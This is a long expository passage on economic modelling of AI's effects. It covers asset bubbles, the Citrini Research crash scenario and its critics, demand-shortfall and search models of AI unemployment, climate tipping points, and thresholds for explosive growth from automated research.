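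Holding such a share can be sensible. If it has a 5% chance each year of losing half its value, it has to rise only about 2.5 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would to compensate. When the technology matures, growth evens out and the bubble collapses. Before the collapse, companies sell new shares and can spend the money on research, and the resulting knowledge remains afterwards.

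The paper also implies that a balanced-growth model can't show whether this kind of bubble will occur. Economists often assume balanced growth, in which output, profits and share prices all grow at the same rate, because it makes a model easier to solve. But the assumption rules out such a bubble in advance, much as fixing employment in a CGE model rules out unemployment.

### What an analyst can defend

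Projections of the direction of price changes are the most defensible, and they need to state who is assumed to own the assets that gain. If most people will share in the gains, existing long-term bonds lose value. The rise in interest rates in the global model of Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, if it lasted twenty years, would cut about 58% from the price of an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end of that period. If workers cannot own the assets that gain, safe bonds hold their value or rise a little, and a pension fund that sold its bonds to prepare for AI would have made a mistake.

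Chow and colleagues note that land could become far more valuable if AI can replace workers but nothing can replace land. This depends on rents keeping pace with economic growth. With δ = 1%, η = 1 and growth of 10%, the discount rate is 11%. Land whose rent also grows by 10% a year then sells for 100 times its yearly rent, the same multiple as before the boom, while land whose rent grows by only 5% sells for about 17 times.

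Whether the stock market as a whole rises or falls depends on η, on how much of the profit goes to companies whose shares investors can already buy, and on how many people buy shares as insurance against losing their income. Projecting the market's level at a given date requires a guess about each of these and about when investors will change their minds.

Any model in which investors foresee the boom can be compared with today's bond yields. In GATE's default run, world output grows by 23% in 2027. If savers expected that pace to last for ten years and behaved as in Chow and colleagues' benchmark, a ten-year inflation-linked bond would now yield about 24%. No rich country's bonds yield anything close to that. The projection could be wrong, investors could have failed to notice what is coming, or bond buyers could expect not to share in the boom.

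## Modelling unemployment, lost demand and collapsing sectors

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", describes a crash that happens because AI works better than investors had hoped. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published it on 22 February 2026 and calls it a scenario, not a prediction. It is written as a memo dated June 2028, when US unemployment stands at 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

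Share prices fell anyway. MishTalk, an economics blog, lists falls of at least 6% for DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone, and at least 4% for Uber, Mastercard and Visa, all of which the memo names. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), this may have been the first market dip that a self-published work of fiction helped to cause. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the dip with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

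The falls in share prices are poor evidence for the scenario, because the memo contained no new facts about these companies. Noah Smith, an economics writer, suspects that traders just got scared and sold the shares it mentioned. He points out in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that rivals could always have copied DoorDash's software, and that DoorDash's profits come from already having so many users.

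Most CGE models can't test such a story, because their builders fix employment and assume that households and investors buy whatever firms produce.

### The chain and what it rests on

Citrini Research tells the story through companies and headlines. Reduced to steps, it looks like this:

| Step in the scenario | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| 1. Firms replace office staff with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI | AI stays cheaper than people even as demand for chips and power grows |
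| 2. Laid-off staff take worse-paid work, which lowers pay there too | Demand for other kinds of work doesn't grow enough to absorb them |
| 3. Workers spend less, including those who fear they are next | Whoever receives the saved wages doesn't make up the difference |
| 4. Firms that sell to consumers lose sales and automate further | Falling sales lead firms to buy more AI, not less |
| 5. Software companies default on their loans, and then house prices fall | Lenders can't absorb the losses without cutting other lending |
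| 6. Governments and central banks fail to restore spending | Their response is too small, too late or aimed at the wrong problem |

Step 4 leads back to step 1, and this loop has at least two natural brakes, though Citrini Research describes it as having none. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities describes one in a report summarised in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than firms use now. The price of computing power would rise, and firms would stop automating any task on which AI cost more than a person.

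If layoffs push down office pay, people become cheaper relative to AI, which also slows their replacement. Lower sales alone don't change which is cheaper. Both rising AI prices and falling wages could have little effect, though. The price of AI of a given quality has been falling steeply, so demand would have to grow very fast to reverse that, and employers rarely cut pay.

Flight also cites job adverts for software engineers, which were up 11% on the year in early 2026, and surveys showing that daily use of AI at work was stable. These figures are evidence that the collapse had not already begun. But Citrini Research also wrote that the loops had not begun, so the figures are weak evidence about what happens in 2028.

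### Who gets the saved wages

Citrini Research gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The $30 million its workers lost becomes other people's income, with $15 million going to AI suppliers and the other $15 million to the company's owners, or to its customers if it cuts prices.

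Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn. If the new recipients also spend 90 cents, on consumption or investment, total spending stays the same. If the recipients spend 50 cents, it falls by $12 million. Spending falls whenever the recipients spend less than the workers did, so Flight overstates what the scenario needs in arguing that labour income must collapse and the owners of capital must spend nothing.

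The memo calls output that never circulates "Ghost GDP". Taken literally, this is a mistake, because national accountants record all output as either sold or added to inventories. But if the people receiving the income want to save more than companies want to invest, goods go unsold, firms cut production, and GDP falls.

Customers also gain, because in the scenario AI agents shop around for insurance and eliminate the 15–20% of premiums that insurers had earned from people who never switched. Josh Barro, who writes the newsletter *Very Serious*, notes that with unemployment at 10.2% the vast majority of people still have jobs, and they now pay less for many things. This weakens step 3 but doesn't remove it, because those premiums were also income for the insurers' staff and shareholders.

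Smith's main complaint is that Citrini Research uses no explicit macroeconomic model, so readers can't see why the economy it describes crashes. According to Daly's *The Convergence Problem*, the economist Mike Konczal used dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, the kind many central banks use, to examine who gets the income. Households and firms in these models plan ahead, and modellers usually assume that prices or wages adjust slowly, so a fall in spending can put people out of work.

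Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, work through the argument in a similar model, but without random shocks. Workers spend everything they earn. The owners of capital, roughly the richest tenth of households, also value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly. AI raises the share of tasks that machines perform from 40% to 43%, and because the tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the capital share of income rises by the same amount. Fornaro and Wolf set machine productivity so that the economy could eventually produce 10% more.

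What it does produce depends on the central bank. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so the rest of output has to match what the owners spend on consumption and investment. If the central bank holds the real interest rate where it was, the owners have no reason to spend more than before, and their income stays the same in dollars. That income is now 43% of output instead of 40%, so output must be smaller:

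new output ÷ old output = 0.40 / 0.43 = 0.93

With Fornaro and Wolf's parameter values, employment ends up about 13% lower, output falls by 7% and workers' income falls by almost 12%. If the central bank instead cuts or raises rates as needed to keep everyone employed, the same technology eventually raises output by 10% and workers' income by 4.5%.

Each automating firm can be acting sensibly in the slump by cutting its own costs, but it also removes some of the other firms' customers, so even a firm that automates can end up selling less. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and they acknowledge that faster scientific progress could raise spending by making people expect higher incomes. But their result shows that step 3 requires only that owners save more than workers and that the central bank doesn't respond, not a financial crisis or strange behaviour.

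### Whether policy can restore the spending

Citrini Research writes that interest rate cuts can't fix the problem because AI, not tight credit, caused it. In Fornaro and Wolf's model they can, since cheaper borrowing makes the owners spend and invest more whatever caused the shortfall. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, similarly argues in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* that monetary and fiscal policy should replace the spending lost in a recession, whatever the source. But he adds that the United States has weak automatic stabilisers (programmes such as food aid whose spending rises by itself in a downturn) and has recently weakened them further.

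Fornaro and Wolf find that inflation is one limit to what a central bank can do alone. If labour's share fell from 60% to 57% before output had risen, real pay would have to fall by 5% for everyone to keep a job. Employers seldom cut nominal pay, so prices would have to rise by about 5% instead. The central bank would face rapid productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation at the same time.

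The other limit comes later, once firms have built their new equipment. Investment then falls back, and the interest rate that keeps everyone employed may drop below zero, but a central bank can hardly cut its own rate that far. Fornaro and Wolf recommend subsidies for employment or cuts in labour taxes, which both lower firms' costs and support workers' incomes. Governments would have to fund these measures when tax revenue may be short. In Citrini's scenario, federal tax receipts are already 12% below forecast, because the government mostly taxes pay. MishTalk reports that Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, has warned that the Fed might not be able to counter job losses from AI.

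Spending could rise before any of this happens. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* describes a simulation in which people become convinced that AI will raise productivity before it has done so. Households spend more because they expect better pay, firms invest more, and inflation rises because supply hasn't caught up (Fortune, 2026). Productivity growth did lag behind expectations at the end of 2025, when US total factor productivity had grown by only 0.32% over four quarters.

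Households in the St. Louis Fed's analysis expect higher incomes, while workers in Citrini's memo expect to lose their jobs, so they save. A modeller who assumes people plan ahead must choose between these expectations, and that choice determines whether spending rises or falls in the first few years.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published the most detailed recent model of AI unemployment, which covers the United States up to 2030. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models.

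In the model, output combines many individual pieces of work, such as one contract review, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The pieces are therefore complements, so cheaper contract reviews don't replace nursing. A person, a person with AI, or a machine does each piece. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers.

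In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment comes from two frictions. First, cognitive workers' pay falls too slowly when demand for them drops. Each year it closes only half the gap to the level at which everyone would keep a job, so firms lay people off. Second, laid-off workers have trouble finding other work. In normal times, a cognitive worker who applies for a job outside cognitive work counts as 0.17 of an ordinary applicant. This falls to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one.

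The capital stock also responds only partly, rising by 3% for every 1% rise in what it earns before depreciation, so owners keep some of the gains as a higher return.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
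| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Result in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income (60% before) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay of cognitive workers, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay of other workers, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
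| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, firms use AI on 12% of the economy's work (0.30 × 0.40). Labour makes up 60% of all costs before AI, so this work makes up about 7%, and each piece becomes about 36% cheaper. The exact calculation gives a productivity gain of 2.9%. GDP rises by more than that because the capital stock grows by 14%.

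The extreme scenario resembles the Citrini memo in its high unemployment, at 11.9% against 10.2% in the memo, and in the fall in labour's share, at 15 points against 10. But Citrini's economy is in recession by 2027, while the extreme scenario's grows by 15% a year. Pay outside office work falls in the memo because former managers crowd into driving jobs. In the extreme scenario it rises by a third, because a much larger output requires more nurses and electricians, and former office workers are slow to move into those jobs.

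### How much the assumptions decide

The estimate that nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts, and Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value for that speed. If pay in the extreme scenario adjusts at once, cognitive workers earn 42% less than without AI and only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If pay instead closes a tenth of the gap to its new level each year, they earn 2.8% more than without AI and 24% are unemployed. GDP differs much less between the two cases, at 37% above the path without AI in the first and 29% above it in the second.

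The supply of capital matters more for GDP and for average pay. If the capital stock rises by 1% instead of 3% for each 1% rise in the return on capital, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher instead of 32%, and the average wage falls by 9% instead of rising by 10%.

Even the 3% looks generous. The capital stock before AI is worth about three and a half years of GDP. Raising it by 56%, as in the extreme scenario, means adding equipment and buildings worth roughly two years of GDP, most of it between mid-2026 and 2030. Korinek and colleagues allow for foreign finance and expect computing equipment to be quick to build, but acknowledge that their figure is higher than historical saving over five years would imply. They also don't link the return on capital to growth. If consumption grew as fast as GDP, the Ramsey rule with the previous section's benchmark values would give an interest rate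 of about 16%, compared with the 8.3% return in their results.

Prices adjust freely in the model, so it can't produce a fall in spending that causes further layoffs. It also has no financial crises, no robots, and no lasting loss of skills for people who change occupation. The paper lists all of these as omissions. Fornaro and Wolf's formula gives a rough idea of how much the missing fall in spending could matter. With the labour shares above and a fixed real interest rate, output would fall by 9% in the substantial scenario and 27% in the extreme one, instead of rising by 8% and 32%. This is a bound rather than a forecast, because no central bank would keep the real interest rate fixed while output fell by 27%.

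The omission could also hide the opposite problem, because an economy trying to build two years' worth of GDP in new capital would be short of savings, not spending. Much of the disagreement between the Citrini memo and the Anthropic Institute paper depends on how much equipment it takes to replace a worker. The memo treats AI as a running cost that lets firms spend less overall. But if replacing workers takes large amounts of new capital, investment makes up for their lost spending.

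The paper's origin could bias its results, but the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Anthropic gains if investors think its products will transform the economy, and loses if governments expect them to cause mass unemployment. Some of the inputs come from records of how people use Claude, which is one AI product among several. However, Korinek and colleagues start from productivity gains only about a quarter as large as an estimate based on Claude conversations. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and a public version lets anyone change the inputs.

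They also asked 10,980 American adults the same questions. With these answers as inputs, the model gives a range whose middle is close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment at 4.6%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it. Such answers are weak evidence about the technology but better evidence about how households might react to news of it, which is what the St. Louis Fed's simulation needs.

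### How trouble in one industry reaches others

In Korinek and colleagues' model, firms don't buy from one another, so there are no supply chains. In a real economy, cost changes pass down the supply chain to customers through prices, and demand changes, such as lost orders, pass back up to suppliers.

Suppose households in the first section's toy economy cut their spending on office services by $10 billion and prices don't change. Office firms then buy about $1 billion less from goods producers, who buy slightly less office work. Sales fall by $11.2 billion across the two industries, and wages fall by $6.5 billion. If workers cut their spending by the full amount of their lost wages and owners of capital don't change theirs, further rounds of cuts bring the total fall in household spending to $26 billion. If workers cut their spending by only half of their lost wages, because they have savings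 or unemployment benefits, the total is under $15 billion.

Input-output data can mislead modellers about which sectors will lose demand. Citrini's best example is a software company that charges its clients for each employee who uses the product. A client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences, even if its output is growing. A standard CGE model ties software purchases to the client's output, so it would project higher sales for the software company. A modeller who knows about these contracts can correct this by making software a complement to labour in the client's production.

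Baqaee and Farhi, whose estimate for the 1970s oil shocks appeared earlier, worked out what happens when such shocks are large. Hulten's theorem gives only the first term below, and they add the second:

change in output ≈ λ × shock + ½ × (change in λ per unit of shock) × shock²

Here λ is the industry's sales as a share of GDP, and the shock is the change in the logarithm of its productivity. If buyers can't easily substitute, λ shrinks when the industry improves and grows when it gets worse. The second term is then negative in both cases, so it reduces gains and deepens losses. For an industry with 20% of spending and an elasticity of 0.5, the exact effects on total output are:

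| Industry's productivity | Fixed weights | Workers can change industry | Workers can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises tenfold | +58% | +34% | +22% |
| Doubles | +15% | +13% | +11% |
| Halves | −13% | −15% | −17% |
| Falls to a tenth | −37% | −51% | −64% |

Now suppose that AI doubles productivity in one such industry while a crisis halves it in another. With fixed weights the two changes cancel exactly, but if workers can't move, total output falls by 9%. An average of gains and losses across industries can therefore look harmless while the economy shrinks. The effect also exists in Korinek and colleagues' model, where the cost saving in the substantial scenario raises productivity by 2.9%, but a cost increase of the same size would lower it by 3.6%.

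A company's failure has an amplified effect when something that other firms need becomes unavailable, for instance because healthy companies can't borrow. But when a travel website fails because its customers switch to a cheaper AI agent, the economy loses no productive capacity, since people still book their holidays.

Citrini's steps from software loans to the wider economy depend on this. In the memo, lenders mark a $5 billion loan to the software company Zendesk down to 58 cents on the dollar, and executives at the big private lenders say that software is only 7–13% of their assets. Suppose a life insurer has $100 of assets, including $10 of software loans, and $8 of capital to absorb losses. If the loans fall to 58 cents on the dollar, it loses $4.20, more than half of its capital. To restore its capital to 8% of its assets without raising money, it has to sell about half of those assets.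 If many insurers sell at once, prices fall and other insurers lose money too. Whether this happens depends on how much capital real insurers hold and how quickly regulators act. Smith considers a financial crisis set off by failing companies one of two vaguely plausible routes to a crash, but thinks neither is likely.

### Can automation lower GDP without a slump?

Another argument is that automation could shrink even a perfectly competitive economy, without any loss of demand or failing lenders, because people stop working when pay gets too low. Once machines that need no workers are good enough to be worth buying, owners move capital to them from older production, which leaves workers with less equipment and lower pay. Some workers then stop working, and for a time the lost output exceeds what the machines add.

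In a small example that produces this result, labour and capital each earn half of income, the capital stock is fixed, and people work half the hours they could but would stop altogether if pay halved. When the machines are 41% more productive than they were when firms first bought them, pay has fallen by 29%, hours by 41% and GDP by 9%. When their productivity has doubled, nobody works and GDP is back at its starting level, after which it rises.

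The example rests on how two supplies respond. Let α be capital's share of income. If the return on capital rises by 1%, competition lowers pay by α/(1 − α) per cent. Let η be the percentage by which hours fall when pay falls by 1%, and ε the percentage by which capital grows when its return rises by 1%. Adding the changes in wage income and capital income gives the first effect on GDP:

change in GDP = α(ε − η) per cent

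GDP falls only if hours respond to pay (η) more strongly than capital responds to its return (ε). The example has η = 1 and ε = 0. Most estimates of η are well below 1, and Korinek and colleagues use 3 for ε and test nothing below 1. A fall in GDP is therefore possible but unlikely to last. It could happen in the first year or two, before anyone can build more machines, or where a minimum wage or generous benefits lead many people to leave work after a small drop in market pay.

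Even a temporary fall would be awkward for governments, because total wages, which make up most of the income they tax, drop by 59% at the lowest point in the example. GDP overstates the loss for people who leave work by choice, because it doesn't count the value of their free time.

### Tools that can show a collapse

Each kind of model above can show part of what Citrini Research describes:

| Type of model | What it can show | What the modeller must supply | What it usually leaves out |
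|---|---|---|---|
| Search models, as in Korinek and colleagues | Unemployment while people change occupation | Job-finding rates and the speed at which pay adjusts | Lost spending, defaults |
| Sticky-price or sticky-wage models, as in Fornaro and Wolf | Slumps in demand and the effect of interest rates | How much each group spends, how slowly wages or prices move | Individual industries and lenders |
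| Network models, as in Baqaee and Farhi | Which industries' losses hurt the others most | Input-output tables and elasticities between inputs | Unemployment, the path over time |
| Agent-based models | Chains of layoffs and defaults | A rule of behaviour for each household, firm and bank | People who foresee the crisis and prepare |

In an agent-based model, thousands of simulated households, firms and banks each follow a simple rule and trade month by month. Markets need not clear, so a crash can develop without an outside shock of similar size. However, small differences in the rules can greatly change the results.

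A small difference in one firm's behaviour can determine whether layoffs spread through an economy. Suppose there are ten firms, and whenever one lays off staff, every firm's sales drop by 1%. The first firm automates and lays off staff regardless of its sales. The second lays people off if sales have fallen by 1%, the third if they have fallen by 2%, and so on up to the tenth at 9%. The first firm's layoffs then set off all the others. If the fourth firm instead waits until sales have fallen by 4%, the chain stops after three firms. The average tolerance for lost sales is almost the same in both cases, and no survey could measure it precisely enough to tell them apart. An agent-based modeller should therefore run the model many times with slightly different rules and report how often the simulated economy collapses.

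No published model yet combines all the channels. Lenzu's framework for monetary policy comes closer than most, linking AI's effects on inflation, the economy's long-run structure and financial stability. He is concerned about AI inflating asset prices and about lenders all relying on the same few models.

Part of the obstacle is computational. Economists often solve sticky-price models as small departures from a steady state, which suits an ordinary recession better than a 15-point fall in labour's share of income. Adding hundreds of industries makes the models harder to solve, because each firm must then forecast what all the others will do. Agent-based modellers avoid this by having simulated agents follow fixed rules, but real people may change their behaviour when a government announces a rescue.

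The other obstacle is a lack of data. The loans in Citrini's story pass through insurers, offshore reinsurers and private funds, and outsiders can rarely see who owes what to whom. No one has observed how quickly laid-off office workers find other jobs when a large part of their profession is looking for work at the same time.

Until a joint model exists, a modeller can alternate between two models. The search model estimates the fall in wage income, the sticky-price model estimates how much spending is lost as a result, and the lost spending goes back into the search model as fewer vacancies. The modeller should repeat this exchange until the figures stop changing, because a single pass misses the feedback loop, which is the part of Citrini's argument most worth testing. If the losses keep growing, either the spiral is real or the two models make contradictory assumptions, for example about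 what the central bank will do.

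## Thresholds and runaway feedback

The spending spiral in Citrini's memo either dies out or keeps growing, depending on how sharply people cut their spending when they lose income. A threshold is the point at which a system switches from one kind of behaviour to another. Climate scientists call a threshold a tipping point when the change is also abrupt and hard to reverse, as when an ice sheet keeps melting after warming stops.

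Most economic models are badly suited to finding thresholds. Their equations are smooth, so small changes in inputs produce small changes in results. Modellers usually look for a single equilibrium, so the simulated economy has no second state to shift into. They also tend to report averages, so one collapse among many ordinary futures shows up only as a mild average loss.

### What a smooth curve hides

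In DICE, the damage from warming rises with roughly the square of the temperature. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, quote Nordhaus's 2018 figures, in which 3°C of warming costs 2.1% of world income and 6°C costs 7.9%. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought that half of all output was a better guess for 6°C. In 2012 he added one steep term to a curve of this kind:

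loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

T is warming in degrees Celsius. Without the last term, the formula gives the first column of losses below.

| Warming | Loss without the steep term | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |

The curves are almost identical up to 2°C, and the world has not yet warmed that far, so a modeller can't choose between them from past output. Weitzman's 50% figure was also a judgement.

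Nordhaus justified the smooth curve by citing a 2008 survey of tipping points, led by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, which he wrote had found no critical ones within 300 years unless warming reached 3°C. Lenton and other critics dispute this, and they are right about the survey, which put the threshold for Arctic summer sea ice at 0.5–2°C and for the Greenland ice sheet at 1–2°C. The 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt after crossing its threshold. A study described in the Potsdam Institute's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026) found that the world could reach up to eight tipping points below 2°C.

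### Why an unlikely disaster can dominate

Weitzman's best-known argument, from 2009, is about probability. If η in the Ramsey rule is 2, people whose consumption falls to a tenth of its earlier level value an extra dollar 100 times as much as before. If their consumption falls to a hundredth, they value the dollar 10,000 times as much.

Suppose the chance of a tenfold fall is 1 in 100, and each further tenfold fall is ten times less likely. An economist works out what a dollar set aside for the future is worth by multiplying the chance of each case by the value of the dollar in that case, then adding the results. The tenfold fall contributes 0.01 × 100, or 1. The hundredfold fall contributes 10 and the thousandfold fall 100, so the total grows without limit. If each further fall were instead 1,000 times less likely, the contributions would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would be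 about 1.1.

Weitzman thought that climate risk was fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve suggests, because scientists have only limited data on how widely outcomes vary and uncertainty about the spread makes extremes more likely. A modeller can get a finite answer by assuming a worst possible loss, but then that assumption determines the answer. The total is 1 if the worst case is a tenfold fall, 11 if it is a hundredfold fall, and 111 if it is a thousandfold fall.

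Nordhaus replied that the result holds only if people are strongly averse to risk, the tail is very fat, and society cannot learn and act in time. With η at 0.5, the same fat tail contributes only 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003. The infinite answer also implies that people would give up almost everything to avoid any chance of ruin, however small, which is not how people behave.

Nordhaus is right that the reasoning behind the infinite answer would also justify implausible conclusions, but his point about learning is weaker if there are tipping points, because people may recognise one only after crossing it. Weitzman's more modest claim, that rare disasters can make up much of the expected damage, holds even in Nordhaus's own estimates. According to Keen and colleagues, he gave a collapse of the Atlantic's main ocean current a probability of 0.6% in a scenario with 3°C of warming, and put the loss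 at 25–30% of world GDP. Despite the low probability, he calculated that the world should be willing to pay 1% of GDP to avoid it, which was about half of his estimate of total damages at that temperature. Rising, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks*, report that damage estimates can be very sensitive to how fat the tail is and where the modeller cuts it off.

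### Adding tipping points to the cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage, in today's dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2021 Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner estimated how much tipping points add to it. They combined published models of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost, shrinking ice sheets and a weaker Atlantic current, into one model that estimates damages for 180 countries.

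"Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system" (Dietz et al., 2021) finds that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25% in its main estimate, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Thawing permafrost and methane escaping from the sea floor have the largest effects. Dietz et al. consider most of their numbers too low, because nobody had modelled some of the tipping points or many of the ways in which one could set off another.

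Others have found much larger effects. Keen and colleagues cite a calculation that Lenton worked on, in which tipping points can raise DICE's social cost of carbon more than eightfold. The result still depends on the probabilities and losses that the modeller assigns to tipping points, so adding them does not settle the argument.

In February 2026 the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, published *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, which draws on the opinions of 68 climate scientists. It challenges forecasts that warming will take 0.5% a year or less off world GDP. Many governments and investors rely on these forecasts, according to E&E News (*Investors delude themselves on climate impacts, report says*). The scientists expect extreme events, shocks that compound one another and failures that spread between sectors. They think damage above 2°C is likely to threaten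 the conditions that growth depends on (The Independent, *Climate crisis could cause global financial crash*).

The survey is good evidence that climate scientists distrust smooth damage curves, but weaker evidence about how much output the world would lose. That loss also depends on how firms, farmers and governments respond, which climate scientists do not study.

### When automated research makes growth accelerate

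The best-known threshold in the economics of AI concerns the automation of research. New ideas raise output, and higher output can fund more research, but ideas also get harder to find. As long as people do the research, a shortage of researchers slows this feedback. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones pointed out that growth could explode if AI automated both production and research.

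Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reduce the question to a single number, Φ. In a simplified version of their model, the economy's growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = g × X^(Φ − 1)

where g is today's growth rate and X is output relative to today. In the version of the full model that continues historical trends, a 1% rise in output pays for 1% more research, which eventually adds a third of a per cent to the stock of ideas. Those ideas raise output by 0.95%, mostly through better machines. That 0.95 is Φ. If each round of the loop returns less than it started with, growth cannot keep accelerating for ever. If it returns more, growth keeps speeding up, and in the equation output becomes infinite on a definite date.

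With growth of 4% a year today, the simplified equation gives:

| Φ | Output after 50 years | Growth rate by then | Output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.7 times today's | 3.6% | Never |
| 1 | 7.4 times | 4.0% | Never |
| 1.05 | 8.2 times | 4.4% | In year 500 |
| 1.5 | Infinite | – | In year 50 |
| 2 | Infinite | – | In year 25 |

An economy just above the threshold of Φ = 1 looks much like one just below it for decades, and the date at which modelled output becomes infinite depends on how far above the threshold the economy is. Since real output cannot become infinite, some limit that the equation leaves out, such as energy or land, must take over by that date.

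*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to several kinds of research in which progress in one speeds up the others. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software and 0.3% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.8% in chips and 0.3% in software. Neither field could keep accelerating alone, since 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each then improves by another 1.1%, so together they are over the threshold. Higher output adds another loop by paying for more research. Growth explodes if all these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

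In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. This is far faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's paper, and the result depends heavily on the assumed returns to research. With GATE's default settings, for example, the software feedback loop stays below the threshold for runaway growth even if AI does all the research, because each doubling of software efficiency slows further progress more than a doubling of research effort speeds it up.

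Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone can sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These are judgements by proponents of the idea, and the piece draws on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so it doesn't independently confirm the simulation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as future work.

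A model can also rule out an explosion by assumption. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) takes the growth of computing power as given. In its model, AI eventually does all the scientific work that growth depends on, and technology then advances at a pace set by the growth of computing power, with no singularity. If a richer economy could buy computing power faster, the model would need to include the feedback from output to computing power that it now leaves out.

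### The tasks that hold growth back

Jones and Tonetti mainly argue that weak links slow any growth explosion. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so the scarcest tasks limit total output. If AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%. That calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the other tasks, as in GATE's default settings, the gain would be about 78%.

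In one simulated future, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace of the past 70 years. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which gives a Φ of 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2% a year and approaches 10% by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

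Even with Φ above 2, the explosion takes about 40 years, and it never happens if people must always do some essential tasks. Under the historical trend, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one in which people always do 3% of tasks. Growth explodes in the end in the first economy and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second. But the two growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so an economist could not tell from decades of data which version was right.

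The historical case is also closer to the threshold than its slow growth suggests. The March 2026 draft, which Jones and Tonetti mark as preliminary, lists 3.46 for a parameter that controls how quickly tasks get harder for machines. But the draft's Φ of 0.95 requires 3.93, which is listed beside it for another parameter, so the two values seem to have been swapped. With 3.46, Φ would be about 1.13, and growth in this cautious scenario would be explosive.

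The remaining disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will automate tasks, which depends on how general it will be. The blog Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because AI will automate the weak links much earlier than Jones assumes. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent a growth explosion if automation spreads across tasks fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's equations imply the same. But Jones and Tonetti base their speeds on the history of machines that each did a few tasks, which is a poor guide to a technology that may learn most of them. That history is more relevant to physical work, because someone still has to build and install the machines.

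### When AI firms undercut human ones

Employment could have a threshold of its own. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind separate an AI system's competence, meaning its skill at tasks, from its coordination, meaning how well copies of it work with others. Better competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel the benefits of dividing up the work. In their worked example, the most productive size for a firm is

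best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

At the human coordination level of 0.75, the best firm size is six. It rises to about 16 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size because a bigger firm is always more productive, and in a large enough market one AI firm makes almost everything.

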